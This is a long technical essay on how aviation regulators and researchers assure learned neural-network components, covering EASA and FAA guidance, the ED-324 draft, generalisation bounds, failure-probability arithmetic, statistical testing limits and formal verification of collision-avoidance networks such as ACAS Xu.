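Christensen and colleagues divided the table into 40 parts and trained a small network on each. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 nodes. On average, the networks gave the correct advisory for 99.65 per cent of the points, which left about 7,500 points with the wrong advisory.

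To verify the trained networks, the team ran them on every grid point in the original table and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In operation, the software checks this list of exceptions first and uses a network only if it finds no entry. The combined system, called a Safety Net, therefore agrees with the table at every grid point. Its generalisation gap is zero because the grid contains no untested inputs.

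**Verification of the deployed model.** Developers often convert a network before installing it, for example by rounding its weights to save memory. If the scores for weak left and strong left are 0.5004 and 0.5001, an error of 0.0004 could reverse their order and change the advisory. EASA therefore requires verification of both the trained network and the version that runs on the aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to check the deployed version's fidelity after integration because they can't establish it from individual hardware and software components. Christensen and colleagues measured an average of about 20 microseconds per HCAS advisory, against an update cycle of one second, but they used their training workstation rather than aircraft hardware.

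The Safety Net meets a demanding verification standard, but its guarantee has limits. A real encounter will almost never fall exactly on the grid. If the grid has points at 10,000 and 11,000 feet, the software treats a distance of 10,400 feet as 10,000, but the guarantee doesn't establish that the advisory for 10,000 feet is right at 10,400. An earlier project used formal verification to prove agreement over continuous regions of the input space, though only for fixed speeds and one value of the time input. The Safety Net will also reproduce any mistakes in the table.

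The network isn't necessary at this reduced scale. A plain list with one byte for each of the 2.15 million advisories would take about 2 megabytes, less than half the size of the Safety Net. The case for using a network depends on the full system, where Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the table has about 1.2 billion states.

Most learned functions have no table of correct answers, so their developers have to argue from a sample. EASA asks for a quantified limit on the generalisation gap, but Christensen and colleagues note that it also acknowledges that theoretical limits are typically too loose for large networks. One of the simplest counts the models that training could have produced. For N possible models and n independent examples, the gap is, with 95 per cent confidence, no more than:

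√((ln N + 3) / 2n)

A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each could take 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ different forms. With a million training examples, the formula gives a limit of 33 percentage points, which is too loose to show that a component is right 99 per cent of the time.

### Conditions that nobody listed

HCAS receives seven numbers, and its ODD lists all seven. The weather can affect its advice only by changing one of those numbers. A camera-based landing system, one of the example applications in EASA's concept paper, receives a picture. Even a greyscale picture with a million pixels and 256 shades has 256^1,000,000 possible versions, a number with about 2.4 million digits. The ODD might list ten conditions, including visibility and the angle of the sun, but the picture also varies in ways that nobody listed, such as fresh tyre marks on the runway, a row of greenhouses beside it or a scratch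 on the lens cover.

A picture can therefore be within every listed range and still be unlike anything in the training data. People who write conventional specifications also forget conditions, but a conventional program uses only the inputs its programmers chose, while a network may use anything in the picture, as the classifier for bears and dogs did when it relied on the snow.

This is a serious problem for an authority that relies on the ODD. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, reports that EASA calls the OD and ODD a "proxy" for traceability. A trace shows why a piece of code exists, but with the ODD an assessor can establish only that an output occurred under conditions the developer had declared. If the camera selects the greenhouses, the assessor knows that the day was clear and the approach was normal, but not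 what in the picture caused the mistake.

Listing operating conditions more carefully would help a little. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA makes the OD and ODD central to learning assurance but gives developers no further guidance on how to define them, and they propose a framework for doing so. A standard method makes it less likely that two teams will describe the same runway differently, or that one of them will leave out a condition such as rain, but it can't supply conditions that nobody has thought of.

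Other researchers start from the data instead of the list. They measure where the examples are dense or sparse, which doesn't require a name for whatever makes a sparse region different. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reviews several such measures and finds promise in one that uses kernel density estimation. This method places a small, smooth hill K over each data point xᵢ and averages the hills:

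f(x) = (1/n) × [K(x − x₁) + K(x − x₂) + … + K(x − xₙ)]

Where f(x) is low, there are few examples nearby and the developer should collect more. According to the same review, the method can show where coverage is low and may work for large datasets. Such a measure could in principle flag a picture that is unusual because of greenhouses beside the runway, even if no one had thought of greenhouses.

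This reply is much stronger for inputs with few dimensions. Suppose each example covers a fifth of the range in every dimension. Covering three dimensions then takes at least 125 examples, while covering 20 takes about 95 trillion. Real pictures fill only a small part of the space, which helps, but nobody can say in advance which part. Developers can also use another network to reduce each picture to a short list of features and measure density among those. But if that network discards the difference between greenhouses and a runway, pictures of the two will appear close together and the density measure won't reveal the problem.

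Data-based measures are also limited to the data a team collected. A region with no examples may be impossible in practice, or it may be common at airports the team never visited. Assessing representativeness is supposed to distinguish these cases, but *Coverage-Driven Verification* finds that most existing work addresses completeness. It cites a joint report by EASA and Collins Aerospace as the most direct treatment of representativeness, and concludes that no comprehensive process yet satisfies EASA's requirements for both completeness and representativeness.

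The objection therefore still applies to cameras, but less strongly. Developers may not have to list every condition if monitoring during flight can detect unfamiliar images. EASA also accepts that some uncertainty will remain, and its concept paper includes separate objectives for reducing the risk when developers can't fully open what it calls the "AI black box".

### Learned AI and learning AI

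The FAA distinguishes between *learned AI*, which stays fixed in operation, and *learning AI*, which continues to adapt. A developer can assess learned AI once, before it enters service. If the developer later retrains it on flight data, the new version is still learned AI but needs its own assessment. The developer could in theory release weekly updates, but only if it completed the safety work for each one.

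Assessing each version of learning AI is impossible because the system may change during a flight, so any assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. For example, a collision avoidance system that adapted to a quiet airport might become worse at handling a busy one, even though it had passed every test before delivery. The FAA regards the assurance of learning AI as a research topic and suggests that it may need new rules, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification.

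EASA expresses the same restriction by requiring developers to freeze the model at approval, while the joint committee uses the word "non-adaptive". Engineers often call the two kinds of training offline and online, but the FAA avoids these terms because readers might think "online" means connected to the internet.

How a component learns is separate from when it stops learning. An aircraft controller trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is learned AI under the FAA's definition, but EASA's 2024 paper and the first issue of ED-324 do not cover reinforcement learning. Both would therefore exclude the aircraft that learned to bank left in Smith and colleagues' example, even if its weights were fixed.

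The FAA also has a rule about language: "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human." It won't describe AI as a copilot or crew member, although AI may perform autopilot functions, and it avoids writing about trust in AI. One reason is that responsibility moves to the system's designer when automation takes over a pilot's task, and describing AI in human terms can make the AI itself seem accountable. The FAA also worries that pilots will expect the system to fail as a person would. A network can perform perfectly for hours and then misread a single picture, without first becoming slow or forgetful as a tired copilot might.

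EASA's language is less literal than the FAA's. It writes about "AI trustworthiness" and "human-AI teaming", and defines collaboration as work towards a shared goal in which the person and the system share "situation awareness". EASA notes that AI systems don't actually have situation awareness and says it keeps the phrase for ease of reading. It needs some way to describe tasks that pass back and forth during a flight, such as controlling speed during a descent. It also considers accountability unaffected by the use of AI at Levels 1 and 2, so the practical difference from the FAA is small. But a pilot who reads only the word "collaboration" won't see EASA's note, a problem the FAA's wording avoids.

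### What the restrictions leave out

EASA and the joint committee limit the use of learned components by assurance level as well as type of learning. Software for air traffic control has its own scales, SWAL and AL, on which lower numbers mean stricter requirements.

| | EASA, initial position for supervised learning | Draft ED-324, first issue |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation in service | Excluded | Excluded |
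| Aircraft systems | Excludes levels A and B | Goes up to level C |
| Air traffic systems, SWAL scale | Excludes 1 and 2 | Goes up to 2 |
| Air traffic systems, AL scale | Excludes 1, 2 and 3 | Goes up to 3 |

The draft standard and EASA set the same limits for aircraft but not for air traffic control. A developer could follow the draft standard for SWAL 2 software, but EASA wouldn't initially accept the product. For unsupervised learning, in which the data have no labels, EASA is stricter and accepts only level D on aircraft.

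Excluding levels A and B leaves out functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, such as a camera that provides the only guidance for landing in fog, or a network that moves the control surfaces with no independent protection. It probably also excludes collision avoidance, since Christensen and colleagues warn that a wrong advisory could lead to a catastrophe. They have shown how a developer might meet the verification objectives for this function, but EASA isn't yet likely to approve it.

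Advisory functions remain, such as the cruising altitude recommendations at level D. A landing camera might qualify at level C if it only supplemented conventional instruments and its failure would at most significantly reduce the safety margin. In conventional systems, designers can sometimes give a part a lower level when an independent part protects against its failures. EASA doesn't currently allow this for items inside an ML constituent.

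The level depends on the aircraft as well as the function. The FAA suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small uncrewed aircraft even for systems that could lead to loss of control. The same network could therefore be acceptable on a small drone but not on an airliner. The FAA considers drones and experimental aircraft good places to gain experience, and it works project by project instead of setting one limit for all.

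EASA says it set its restriction because there is little operational experience and because acceptable methods are missing for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The joint committee hasn't agreed on guidance for levels A and B either. As a result, learned components can't yet take over many of the functions where a better system might prevent the most deaths.

### The position in December 2026

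None of these documents is yet a binding rule or a finished standard. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It responds to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems aviation law must reflect. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month consultation. The notice is the first step of a longer task based on the 2024 concept paper. Later steps will add general guidance and then adapt the rules for particular parts of aviation.

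ED-324 is late. EUROCAE's web page earlier gave a target of 31 December 2025, the committee's slides from August 2025 gave June 2026, and EUROCAE now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments by August 2025. EUROCAE has also changed the title from a "process standard" for "certification approval" to "development and assurance considerations", which sounds less prescriptive. Supporting information, example applications and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. The committee has published a taxonomy of AI terms, but SAE International states that the taxonomy isn't intended to provide objectives or safety guidance.

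On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge) and Level 3 applications, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The accounts by mefby and by Christensen and colleagues indicate several changes to the vocabulary:

| Term | 2024 issue | Proposed 2026 issue |
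|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Technology that generates outputs for objectives set by people | A system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs |
| Constituent | "AI/ML constituent", made up of whole hardware or software items | "AI constituent", which can also be part of an item |
| Assurance of the AI | Learning assurance | Learning assurance, with a counterpart for knowledge-based systems |
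| Lowest AI level | Level 1, assistance to a person | Level 0, background analysis with no direct user |
| Generalisation | One objective for a quantified limit | Separate objectives for a limit set in advance and for later verification |

The new constituent is closer to ED-324's, which can also be part of an item. Splitting the generalisation objective separates theory from testing. Christensen and colleagues expect their Safety Net to satisfy the later verification, but accept that the theoretical bounds are still too loose for large networks.

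Another proposal would give developers credit for accidents that a system prevents, which they don't get at present. According to mefby, a developer who shows that a system makes operations safer overall could earn a reduction of one assurance level, subject to a decision by an EASA board. The level couldn't fall below a set minimum, and the reduction wouldn't apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. This would change what an assurance level means, because a level C system might have failures as severe as those of an ordinary level B system.

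Such a reduction might not bring the system within the scope of ED-324. The committee's slides rule out using the standard if the hazard assessment gives a level above C, and a net safety benefit doesn't change that assessment. Unless the two documents are aligned, a developer could have EASA's agreement to work at level C but no industry standard to follow.

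## Can a failure probability be given to a neural network?

EASA will initially accept learned components on aircraft only up to assurance level C, which usually corresponds to a limit of about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. When the safety assessment is quantitative, it must include a failure probability for the learned component, which it does not need for conventional software. EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, outlines how a developer might derive a system's failure probability from a model's error rate.

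### From an error rate to a failure probability

Suppose a camera on an aircraft takes ten pictures a second during the approach, and a neural network decides whether each picture shows a vehicle on the runway. Ordinary code collects the answers in groups of five and warns the crew if at least three of the five are yes.

The developer first describes the network's inputs, outputs and surrounding code, then lists the failure modes. This network can report a vehicle on an empty runway, which may make the crew abandon a good landing, or miss a vehicle that is there, which may lead to a collision.

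Each failure mode needs a metric that reflects its hazard, because a poor choice can hide the problem. This happened in MLEAP, a research project that Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for EASA. The project's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), describes one network that looked for lightning damage on aircraft. Its precision was 98.9 per cent, so nearly everything it reported was real damage, but it found only 5 of the 13 strikes (38.5 per cent) in a very small test. The team wrote that the network met the application's accuracy objective, but also warned that it was missing strikes.

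For false alarms, a suitable metric is the share of empty-runway frames on which the network reports a vehicle. The developer first measures this on the training data. If eᵢ is 1 when the network is wrong about picture i and 0 when it is right, the in-sample error is the average over all n pictures:

E_in = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

The out-of-sample error, E_out, is the probability of a mistake on a new picture from the same source. It equals the in-sample error plus the generalisation gap G:

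E_out = E_in + G

Nobody can calculate the gap G exactly, because that would require every frame the camera might ever take. The developer instead looks for a limit that G is unlikely to exceed. If the in-sample error is 1 per cent and the limit on G is 0.5 percentage points, the network should be wrong on at most 1.5 per cent of new frames.

EASA wants the performance requirement to include this limit on the gap as a margin. If the warning system can tolerate errors on 2 per cent of frames, the network's error rate on the training data must be no more than 1.5 per cent, and this network meets that requirement. If the limit were 3 points, no network could pass. In that case, EASA suggests constraining the training further to lower the limit, or changing the system's design.

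The last part of the calculation covers post-processing, which here is the three-in-five rule. If p is the probability of an error on each frame and errors are independent, the probability of a false alarm in a group of five is:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p at 1.5 per cent, P is about 3.3 in 100,000. A mediocre network seems to have become a fairly reliable warning system.

### Errors that come together

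The formula holds only if errors on different frames are independent. An aircraft on approach at 70 metres per second moves only 7 metres between frames, so a shadow that looks like a lorry in one frame will also appear in the next, with the same sunlight and the same dirt on the lens. A frozen network usually gives similar outputs for such similar images. If the five frames are always all right or all wrong, the three-in-five rule has no effect and the probability of a false alarm is 1.5 per cent, about 450 times the figure calculated by assuming independence.

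Engineers met the same problem when they had separate teams write programs for one task, hoping the programs would fail on different inputs. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why even independently written versions tend to fail together. Some inputs are harder than others, so one version's failure on an input suggests that the input is hard and that the second version is more likely to fail on it too. The argument is stronger for successive camera frames, because they resemble each other far more than two teams' programs do.

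Even slight correlation between errors can make false alarms much more common. Suppose one group in 1,000 is wrong in every frame, while errors in all the other groups are independent and the average error rate stays at 1.5 per cent. The probability of a false alarm is then about 1 in 1,000, or 31 times the independent figure, although those groups contain only a fifteenth of the errors. The result would be worse than under complete correlation if every group with errors had exactly three wrong frames. In that case 2.5 per cent of groups would raise a false alarm, which is more than the error rate on single frames. EASA rightly qualifies its expectation that post-processing will improve performance with the word "usually". A developer should replay recorded approaches and count the false alarms, since the frame error rate alone doesn't determine how many there will be.

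The result also has to be in the right unit. Safety targets apply to flight hours, while a network's error rate applies to inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), give the conversion for a system that receives K inputs an hour for t hours and fails on each with probability p:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

When the result is small, it is close to Ktp. A two-minute approach contains 240 groups of five frames, so even the figure of 3.3 in 100,000, which assumes independence, means a false alarm on about 0.8 per cent of approaches.

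Suppose each flight lasts an hour and the limit on false alarms is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If errors on frames were independent, a network that was wrong on 0.16 per cent of frames would meet the limit. If the five frames in each group were always right or wrong together, the network could be wrong on only one frame in 24 million. Only the first requirement looks achievable, so a developer has a strong incentive to assume independence. Butler and Finelli calculate that a flight-control program with ten inputs a second can have a failure probability of only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input if the limit for a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹.

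### Two kinds of uncertainty

EASA asks developers to list the sources of uncertainty in a component's performance and sort them into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, for example when the training data doesn't cover the whole ODD or the ODD itself is incomplete. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, such as sensor noise or labelling mistakes. If the developer has few pictures of wet runways, collecting more will reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but some noise from the camera's sensor will remain however many pictures are collected.

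For the safety assessment, developers have to minimise aleatory uncertainty, assess its effects on the whole system and allow for it conservatively in any calculation. EASA leaves epistemic uncertainty to learning assurance, which is not given a probability, so the 1.5 per cent figure depends on how well that work was done. If the developer forgot to include wet runways in both the training and the test data, for example, the figure does not allow for them.

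Labelling mistakes limit how precisely a network's failure probability can be measured, even in familiar conditions. If 0.5 per cent of the labels are wrong and the network's outputs differ from 1 per cent of the labels, its true error rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. That uncertainty may be tolerable, but to show an error rate of one in 100,000, the developer would need labels with roughly the same error rate.

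### How tight the limits are in practice

EASA allows two ways to bound the generalisation gap, one based on the model's complexity and the other on an evaluation using separate data. The simplest bound based on complexity is far too loose, even for a small network trained on a million examples. Researchers have developed better bounds that account for factors such as the size of the weights and how far they moved during training.

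The MLEAP team used four of these on three aviation applications: a network for detecting dents in aircraft, another for transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, and a set of small networks that reproduced the tables of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system. The limits apply to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and are useful only if they are well below 1.

| Application | Weights in the network | Limits calculated before training | Limits calculated after training |
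|---|---|---|---|
| Finding dents | 7 million | 2,250 to 1.6 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcribing speech | 310 million | 810 to 3 billion | 7 to 16,425 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | 0.02 to 1.2 | 0.008 to 0.1 |

Each ACAS Xu network had about a thousand training examples for every weight. The other two had far fewer examples than weights, and the team estimated that a tight limit would require more than a billion examples. Even the good result for ACAS Xu doesn't directly limit the number of wrong advisories, since a tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly equal scores.

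The team also tried to design a network with a better limit. Using a standard set of clothing pictures, they removed layers and filters until about 425,000 weights were left, and one of the limits fell from 14.4 to 0.8. Added to a training loss of about 0.2, this guaranteed only that the average loss was below 1, which corresponds to giving the correct garment a probability of about 37 per cent. Accuracy on the test pictures fell from 91 to 89 per cent, so the developer of a safety function would have had to accept a slightly worse network to get a slightly better guarantee.

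*MLEAP*, the project's executive summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, concludes that the formulas can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. An inconclusive limit isn't evidence of a bad network. On the clothing pictures, the measured gap in the loss never exceeded 0.4, even where the calculated limits were in the tens.

Evaluation on separate data works much better for estimating a single average error rate. If a finished network makes 17 mistakes on 1,700 independent test pictures, a standard calculation puts its error rate below 1.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, however many weights it has. The calculation requires a test set that played no part in choosing the network. If the developer tries a hundred networks on the same 1,700 pictures and keeps the best, its low error rate may be due to luck. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural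 Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) accepts that a developer may evaluate several models on the test set, but warns that doing so without careful control can invalidate the guarantee.

A developer can show with good evidence, and at modest cost, that a network has an error rate of about 1 per cent. It is harder to show that a network meets aviation targets because the error rates they allow are much lower.

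### What testing without failures can show

The best possible test result is no failures at all. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5 per cent likely:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a developer can claim a failure probability below 1 per cent after 300 trials without a failure. ISO 21448 uses the same arithmetic for false alarms, but with kilometres instead of trials.

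If each trial is an hour of flight, supporting a claim of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours. A claim of 10⁻⁹ takes 3 billion hours without a failure before the first passenger flight, which is equal to the working lives of 50,000 aircraft at 60,000 hours each.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, reach the same conclusion by assuming that a system has a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight and calculating how long testers would wait to see one failure. The average wait is more than 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Correcting each bug and extrapolating the improvement doesn't reduce the time enough. They fitted a trend to data from six programs and calculated how long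 it would take to find the last bug before each program reached the target. The results ranged from tens of thousands of years to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini express the limit as a degree of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it this probability of surviving another t hours:

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000, so it must run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of surviving a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that aviation's 10⁻⁹ requirement was among those that prompted their earlier paper. Even so, they consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers treat the rest of the risk numerically.

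*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software validation at its most demanding integrity level, but that IEC also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

Systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, tested at ten inputs a second, would take about 16 days to assess against the 10⁻⁹ target. They set such systems aside because a real-time controller receives many inputs every second. With a neural network, computing time is no longer the obstacle, because a computer can process stored pictures much faster than an aircraft can fly approaches. The developer instead needs independent pictures with correct labels, and because frames from one approach are so alike, it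 is safer to count approaches than frames. Claiming a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵ per approach would take 300,000 recorded approaches with no false alarm. The 360 million frames in those recordings would not support a stronger claim about approaches.

Developers can reduce the number if they have good reasons for confidence before the test. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method that analysts have applied to neural networks, needs only a partial statement of that confidence. Suppose the developer is sure to degree θ that the failure probability is no higher than ε, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit b. The method assumes the least favourable opinion consistent with that statement. After n trials without failure, confidence in the limit is at least:

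θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If the developer is 90 per cent sure that the camera raises a false alarm on no more than one approach in a million, about 83,000 approaches without a false alarm are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000. A developer who is only 50 per cent sure needs about 327,000, slightly more than the rule of three requires.

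The saving therefore depends on whether anything justifies the 90 per cent. Proofs that a network's answer is stable around known examples may help, and so may a record of success with the same development process. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion about a process, and then sees it succeed in all n attempts, should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. Eight successes in eight attempts give 90 per cent. But each of those eight projects would first have had to show a failure rate of one in a million, which takes 3 million failure-free approaches under the rule of three.

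### Weighting inputs by how often they occur

All these calculations require test inputs that occur in the same proportions as in service. Reliability engineers call these proportions the operational profile. If the test data have different proportions, developers can divide the inputs into classes, measure the error rate pᵢ in each, and weight it by the share wᵢ of inputs that belong to that class in service:

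E_out = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

For the runway camera, the classes might be three lighting conditions. The invented figures below compare an ordinary airport with one where aircraft often land towards the setting sun.

| Condition | Error rate per frame | Share at the ordinary airport | Share at the sunset airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5% | 90% | 81% |
| Haze | 4% | 9% | 9% |
| Low sun ahead | 19% | 1% | 10% |
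| **Weighted average** | | **1.0%** | **2.7%** |

The developer can collect as many pictures of low sun as the measurement needs, without treating low sun as common. This eases the conflict between making the data complete and making it representative. It also gives a separate figure for each airport, instead of the one overall figure that a single test set gives.

Some methods for neural networks use much smaller classes. They divide the input space into cells around labelled examples, estimate the fraction of each cell that the network would get wrong, and multiply it by the probability that an input falls in that cell. These methods give more weight to a weakness in a common situation than to one that only an artificial picture would expose. But the number of cells grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, and someone has to estimate how often inputs fall in each one. Both are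 serious obstacles for raw camera images.

A cautious analyst has to assume that the network is always wrong in cells without test data. If those cells account for one frame in 1,000, the analyst can't claim an error rate below 0.1 per cent, however well the network does elsewhere. To claim a lower rate, the analyst has to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Littlewood and Strigini reject assumptions of this kind for conventional software, because its outputs can change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. A network's outputs may change more smoothly, but the stickers that fool vision systems show that an analyst can't take this for granted.

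Littlewood and Strigini also wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to describe the relevant differences. Weighting by class is a partial answer that works if the error rate within each class is the same in every environment. If the camera works in low sun over grass but not over water, the developer needs two classes for low sun, and may not discover this until the aircraft flies to a coastal airport.

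### Averages and changing conditions

EASA points out in the concept paper that even an accurate error rate is an average, and asks developers to take this into account. Suppose a painted sign beside the runway at one airport looks like a lorry to the network, which raises a false alarm on every approach there. If 1 per cent of all approaches are to that airport, the developer can correctly report an average false alarm rate of 1 per cent. Crews who land there every day will learn to ignore the warning, even when there really is a lorry.

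The FAA's limits are average probabilities of failure per flight hour. For random hardware failures, an average describes each flight fairly well, because a part may break on any flight. A frozen network makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same input, so the same average can come from many safe flights and a few on which failure is certain. Galibert and colleagues raise this problem when they ask what 95 per cent accuracy means and how the 5 per cent of errors are distributed.

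EASA advises developers to find the conditions in which errors cluster, so that they can limit the operation or change the design. For the camera, they might switch the warning off at the airport with the sign. The search works for regions large enough to appear in the data. A region that accounts for one approach in 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 representative approaches. The search may well miss smaller regions. These add little to the average, but a catastrophic failure on even one approach in a million is far too frequent.

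The other objection is that conditions change. A limit on the generalisation gap applies only to new data from the same source as the old. Cima and colleagues say that any guarantee on unseen data requires the inputs to fit the distribution identified during development. According to EASA's MLEAP report, the assumption that the data represent real use does not hold in practice.

If 2 per cent of the frames in service are unlike any in the test data, and the network is wrong on all of them, an error rate of 1.5 per cent becomes about 3.5 per cent, which might still be manageable. But if the claimed rate is one error in 100,000 frames, new conditions on one frame in 100,000 can double it. Claims of very low error rates therefore need much stronger evidence about future conditions, which no amount of testing on old data can supply.

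EASA accordingly expects developers to keep checking the figure after approval. They have to choose metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance and record data that would reveal a change in conditions, and they may repeat the original safety analysis with the new data. A fleet making 1,000 approaches a day would accumulate 300,000 in ten months, enough to support a claim of 10⁻⁵ per approach if there were no false alarms. This plan is reasonable for a warning that supplements other instruments, because the crew can land safely without it, but for a function with a limit of 10⁻⁹ the same fleet would need more than 8,000 years to collect enough data.

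## What does it mean to verify a learned controller?

No fleet could fly enough hours to demonstrate a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. This makes mathematical proof attractive, since a proof can cover every input in a region, including untested ones. In certification, verification means checking that a system complies with its specification. Neural network researchers usually use the word to mean proving one particular property, and they apply it to at least four different claims.

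### Four claims with one name

Local robustness concerns the neighbourhood of one known input x₀. The claim is that the network N gives the same label to every nearby input:

N(x) = N(x₀) whenever |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

For a picture, xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel, and ε is often 1/255 of the full range, or one shade. The claim doesn't establish that the label was right, since a network that labelled every picture "empty road" would be perfectly robust. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, describes such tests as narrow and artificial because real pictures change through rain, fog and alterations to the scene. Fog can change nearly every pixel by much more than one shade.

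An input-output property covers a whole region X of inputs and requires every output to be in an acceptable set Y:

N(x) ∈ Y for every x ∈ X

Suppose X contains every encounter in which another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, and Y contains the outputs that command a turn. A proof that the network's output is in Y for every encounter in X covers more encounters than any simulator could run. But someone has to define X and Y, which is much harder for camera images than for distances and angles. The proof also covers only a single output, not how the aircraft responds or what the network commands next.

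Forward invariance covers the closed loop, in which each command moves the vehicle and its new position becomes the next input. If a vehicle in state s moves to f(s, u) after command u, a set S is forward invariant when:

f(s, N(s)) ∈ S for every s ∈ S

A vehicle that starts in S then stays in S for as long as it runs. If S contains no collisions, the vehicle never collides. Reachability analysis gives a similar result for a limited time. Analysts start from a set R₀ of possible states and calculate, one step at a time, where the loop can take the vehicle:

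Rₖ₊₁ = { f(s, N(s)) : s ∈ Rₖ }

If none of the sets up to R₅₀ contains a collision, the vehicle is safe for 50 steps. Neither result accounts for differences between the model f and the real vehicle, or between the true state and the measured state.

A probabilistic guarantee allows some exceptions:

P(N(x) is correct) ≥ 1 − δ, with x drawn from the operational profile

Bensalem and colleagues add up the probabilities of the inputs a network gets wrong, and equate the total with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. Developers usually support a claim about this probability with statistical bounds from testing. The claim doesn't identify which inputs fail, and it applies only to the input profile the developer assumed. It is useful because it can be true of an imperfect network. Bensalem and colleagues argue that failures of learned models are so easy to find that a perfect model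 is unlikely to exist for any real-world application. If they are right, claims about every input in a wide region will often be false.

### Interval bounds by hand

Many verification tools start by calculating limits on the output. Suppose a very small network decides how hard a car brakes. Input x₁ is the car's speed and x₂ is how close the obstacle ahead is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A positive output y brakes and a negative output accelerates. The hidden layer has two neurons, each of which replaces a negative sum with zero:

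h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

An engineer wants to prove that the car never accelerates for any inputs in these ranges. Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 0 | 2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 |
| y | 0 − 1 = −1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The result is sound because each interval contains every value the quantity can take, so no input can produce an output below −1. If a lower bound of −1 were enough, the proof would be complete.

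The result is also loose. The true minimum of y is 0, so the property holds, but interval analysis can't prove it because it bounds each neuron separately. An output of −1 would require h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 for the same input. No input produces both, because h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only at full speed with the obstacle at its furthest. In a deeper network, the gap between the computed and true bounds usually grows from layer to layer.

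Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ exactly. A straight line between the ends of its range limits the other neuron, so h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. Substituting both gives:

y ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.5

This halves the slack, and splitting the problem into two cases removes the rest. If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = 2x₂; otherwise, y = x₁ + x₂. Neither value can be negative, so the proof is complete.

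Each undecided neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could give 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools therefore use branch and bound. They calculate limits first, split the problem only where the limits are too loose, and repeat the calculation on each part.

### ACAS Xu, one output at a time

The best-known test of these methods is the neural-network version of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance tables, which takes up only about 3 megabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). It consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and receives the five remaining inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

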